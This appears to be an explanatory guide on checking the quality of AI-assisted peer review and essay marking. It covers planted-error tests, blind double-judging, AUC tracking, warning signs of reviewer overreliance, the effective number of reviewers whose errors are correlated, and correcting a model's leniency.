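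Parallel marking can save work where two people would otherwise mark everything. Suppose a university double-marks 500 dissertations, which takes 1,000 readings. If a model replaces the second marker, and a second person reads only the 15% on which the marks differ widely, the total falls to 575 human readings. The first marker has to finish before seeing the model's mark. Using the model's mark alone where its confidence is highest would save more, but if Wonkhe is right, students could challenge those marks because no expert had read the work.

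### Planting errors on purpose

Even with rules in place, reviewers may miss the model's mistakes. An organiser can test for this by planting errors in the model's suggestions for items with a well-established score.

If reviewers catch 18 of 30 planted errors, the catch rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 42% to 75%. They might be missing anywhere from a quarter to more than half of such errors. Catching 72 of 120 would narrow the interval to about 51% to 68%.

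A test that plants errors in the AI's suggestions should also include correct suggestions, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error. The errors should include marks that are too high and too low, and mistakes that take expertise to spot as well as simple misquotations. Reviewers differ greatly in which of these they catch, so a test made up of 30 misquoted figures would overstate how well they catch errors in general. To avoid harming anyone, a conference can use past papers, and a university can use current work if it corrects the planted marks before releasing the results. Reviewers should know that tests take place, but not which items are tests, and planted errors should be rare enough that reviewers do not start suspecting every suggestion.

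Showing reviewers a wrong suggestion tests whether they adopt the model's mistakes. Reviewers may also overlook a flaw because the model did not mention it, and material from AAAI could be used to test this. AAAI researchers had a model insert 783 flaws into versions of published papers, then checked which ones the reviewing system found. It found 63.9% of them overall, but only 44.8% of those concerning a paper's significance.

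The system therefore missed about 283 flaws. A conference could give the papers containing them to two groups of reviewers, one with the AI's review attached and one without, and count how many of the flaws each group finds. If both groups miss a flaw equally often, the flaw is hard to find, and its absence from the AI's review did no extra harm.

### Judging a random sample twice

Planted errors cover only the mistakes an organiser thought of. To find other mistakes, two extra people can judge a random sample of ordinary items without seeing the model's output or anyone else's score.

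The second blind judge makes it possible to measure how much people disagree when no model is involved. If an assisted reviewer and a blind judge differ by two points on a typical paper, and the two blind judges also differ by two points, the model may not have caused the assisted reviewer's disagreement.

Leniency can be detected with a fairly small sample of this kind. If the difference between an assisted score and a blind one has a standard deviation of two points, 100 papers are enough to estimate the average difference to within about 0.4. A reduced ability to tell good papers from bad is much harder to detect. In the rough estimates from ICLR, the correlation with another reviewer's rating is 0.33 for unassisted reviews and 0.27 for assisted ones. A conference would need at least about 1,800 papers to distinguish two such correlations reliably. ICLR could manage this, but a single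 university department could not and would have to rely more on planted errors.

The organiser can also use the blind sample to track the AUC. One blind judge's scores become the reference standard, and the organiser tests the model, the assisted reviewers and the other blind judge against them. All three AUCs will look low because one person's scores are noisy, but the comparison between them is fair. Tracking them over time, along with the share of wrong suggestions that reviewers accept, helps to locate a problem.

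| What changes | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The model's AUC falls and the blind judge's does not | A new model version, new instructions or unfamiliar topics | Test the model alone again |
| The assisted AUC falls, the model's does not, and reviewers accept more wrong suggestions | Reviewers are checking less | Reduce workloads; ask for a rating before showing the suggestion |
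| All three AUCs fall | The items are closer in quality, or the reference scores are noisier | Retest on a fixed set of old items |
| The assisted AUC stays no higher than the model's | Reviewers are not improving the ranking | Change what reviewers see, or give them different items |

Small changes between rounds are often due to chance. If reviewers caught 18 of 30 planted errors in one round and 13 in the next, luck could easily explain the drop, so it is better to pool several rounds before retraining anyone. Changes to the model can also make rounds harder to compare. AAAI did not update its system during the review period, so every paper got the same version. An organisation that rents a model from a company should rerun its fixed set of old items whenever the company updates the model.

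### Warning signs between tests

Some signs of trouble appear in ordinary records, without any reference standard. Reviewers may approve suggestions faster than they used to, or edit the wording but rarely the score. Their scores may drift towards the model's usual range, such as 6 to 7 on a ten-point scale. Their reviews may also start to repeat phrases the model often uses, even when the reviewers say they wrote the text themselves.

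Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation. Reviewers get faster with practice, a draft may need only changes to its wording, and scores can rise because that year's submissions are better. Reviewers who use a model only to polish their English will pick up its phrases without adopting its opinions. Several signs together are more worrying, especially if the same reviewer approves suggestions in less time than it takes to read the work.

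A review's length used to be some evidence of effort, but it no longer is. Emi found that ICLR reviews with more AI text were longer and describes much of the extra text as filler. Typical criticisms were requests for a larger test set, or for experiments very similar to ones already in the paper. An area chair can instead look for criticisms that could apply only to the paper under review.

A warning sign justifies having someone judge the item again without seeing the model's evaluation, but it doesn't prove misconduct. If people had written all 76,139 ICLR reviews, a detector that wrongly flags one human-written review in 1,000 would still have led to about 76 false accusations.

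### Why four reviewers can count as fewer than two

Conferences use several reviewers partly because their mistakes tend to cancel out. This works less well if the reviewers consult the same model and make the same mistakes. If *n* reviewers are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, their average is as accurate as that of

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

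independent reviewers.

The formula follows from the variance of an average. If each reviewer's error has variance σ², the error in the average has variance σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. For *k* independent reviewers, it is σ²/*k*. Setting the two equal and solving for *k* gives the effective number.

With illustrative values, four reviewers count as 2.5 if *r* is 0.2 and as 1.4 if *r* is 0.6. Recruiting more people cannot make up the difference, because the effective number never exceeds 1/*r*, which is 5 in the first case and about 1.7 in the second.

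The area chair may trust the scores more when they are less accurate, because reviewers who share errors also agree more. If each reviewer's error has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, raising the correlation between their errors (*r*) from 0.2 to 0.6 shrinks the typical spread among their scores for one paper from about 1.3 points to 0.9. The typical error in their average grows from about 0.9 points to 1.3.

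To estimate *r*, the correlation between reviewers' errors, an organiser has to subtract a reference score from each rating and correlate the differences. Correlating the raw scores doesn't give *r*, because good reviewers also agree when they are right. The reference should average several blind judgements, since any error in it enters every difference and makes the reviewers' errors look more alike than they are.

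Limiting how many of a paper's reviewers use the model helps somewhat. If two of the four use it and their errors correlate at 0.6, while every other pair correlates at 0.2, the four reviewers are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. ICML's mix of reviewers could help in this way for papers that allowed Policy B, if the reviewers follow their policies. AAAI's arrangement also makes shared errors easier to see, because an area chair can compare the human reviews with the labelled AI review and notice when three people make the same argument as the AI. Asking reviewers to use different models is less promising, since different models often make the same mistakes.

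### Correcting the average without correcting the ranking

A small sample of human scores can remove a model's leniency on average. The corrected average is

model's average for all items + average of (human score − model's score) in the sample.

Suppose a model gives 2,000 essays an average of 64. Experienced markers score a random 100 of them, and their marks average four points below the model's for the same essays. The best estimate of the true average is then 60. If the differences have a standard deviation of 8, the margin of error is about 1.6 points. Markers can use this method to check whether marking standards have changed since last year without marking the other 1,900 essays.

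The markers must not see the model's marks first, or anchoring could hide much of the leniency.

Subtracting four points from every essay's score changes who reaches a fixed pass mark, but not how the essays rank. If the model's scores did not separate weak essays from strong ones, someone still has to read the essays.
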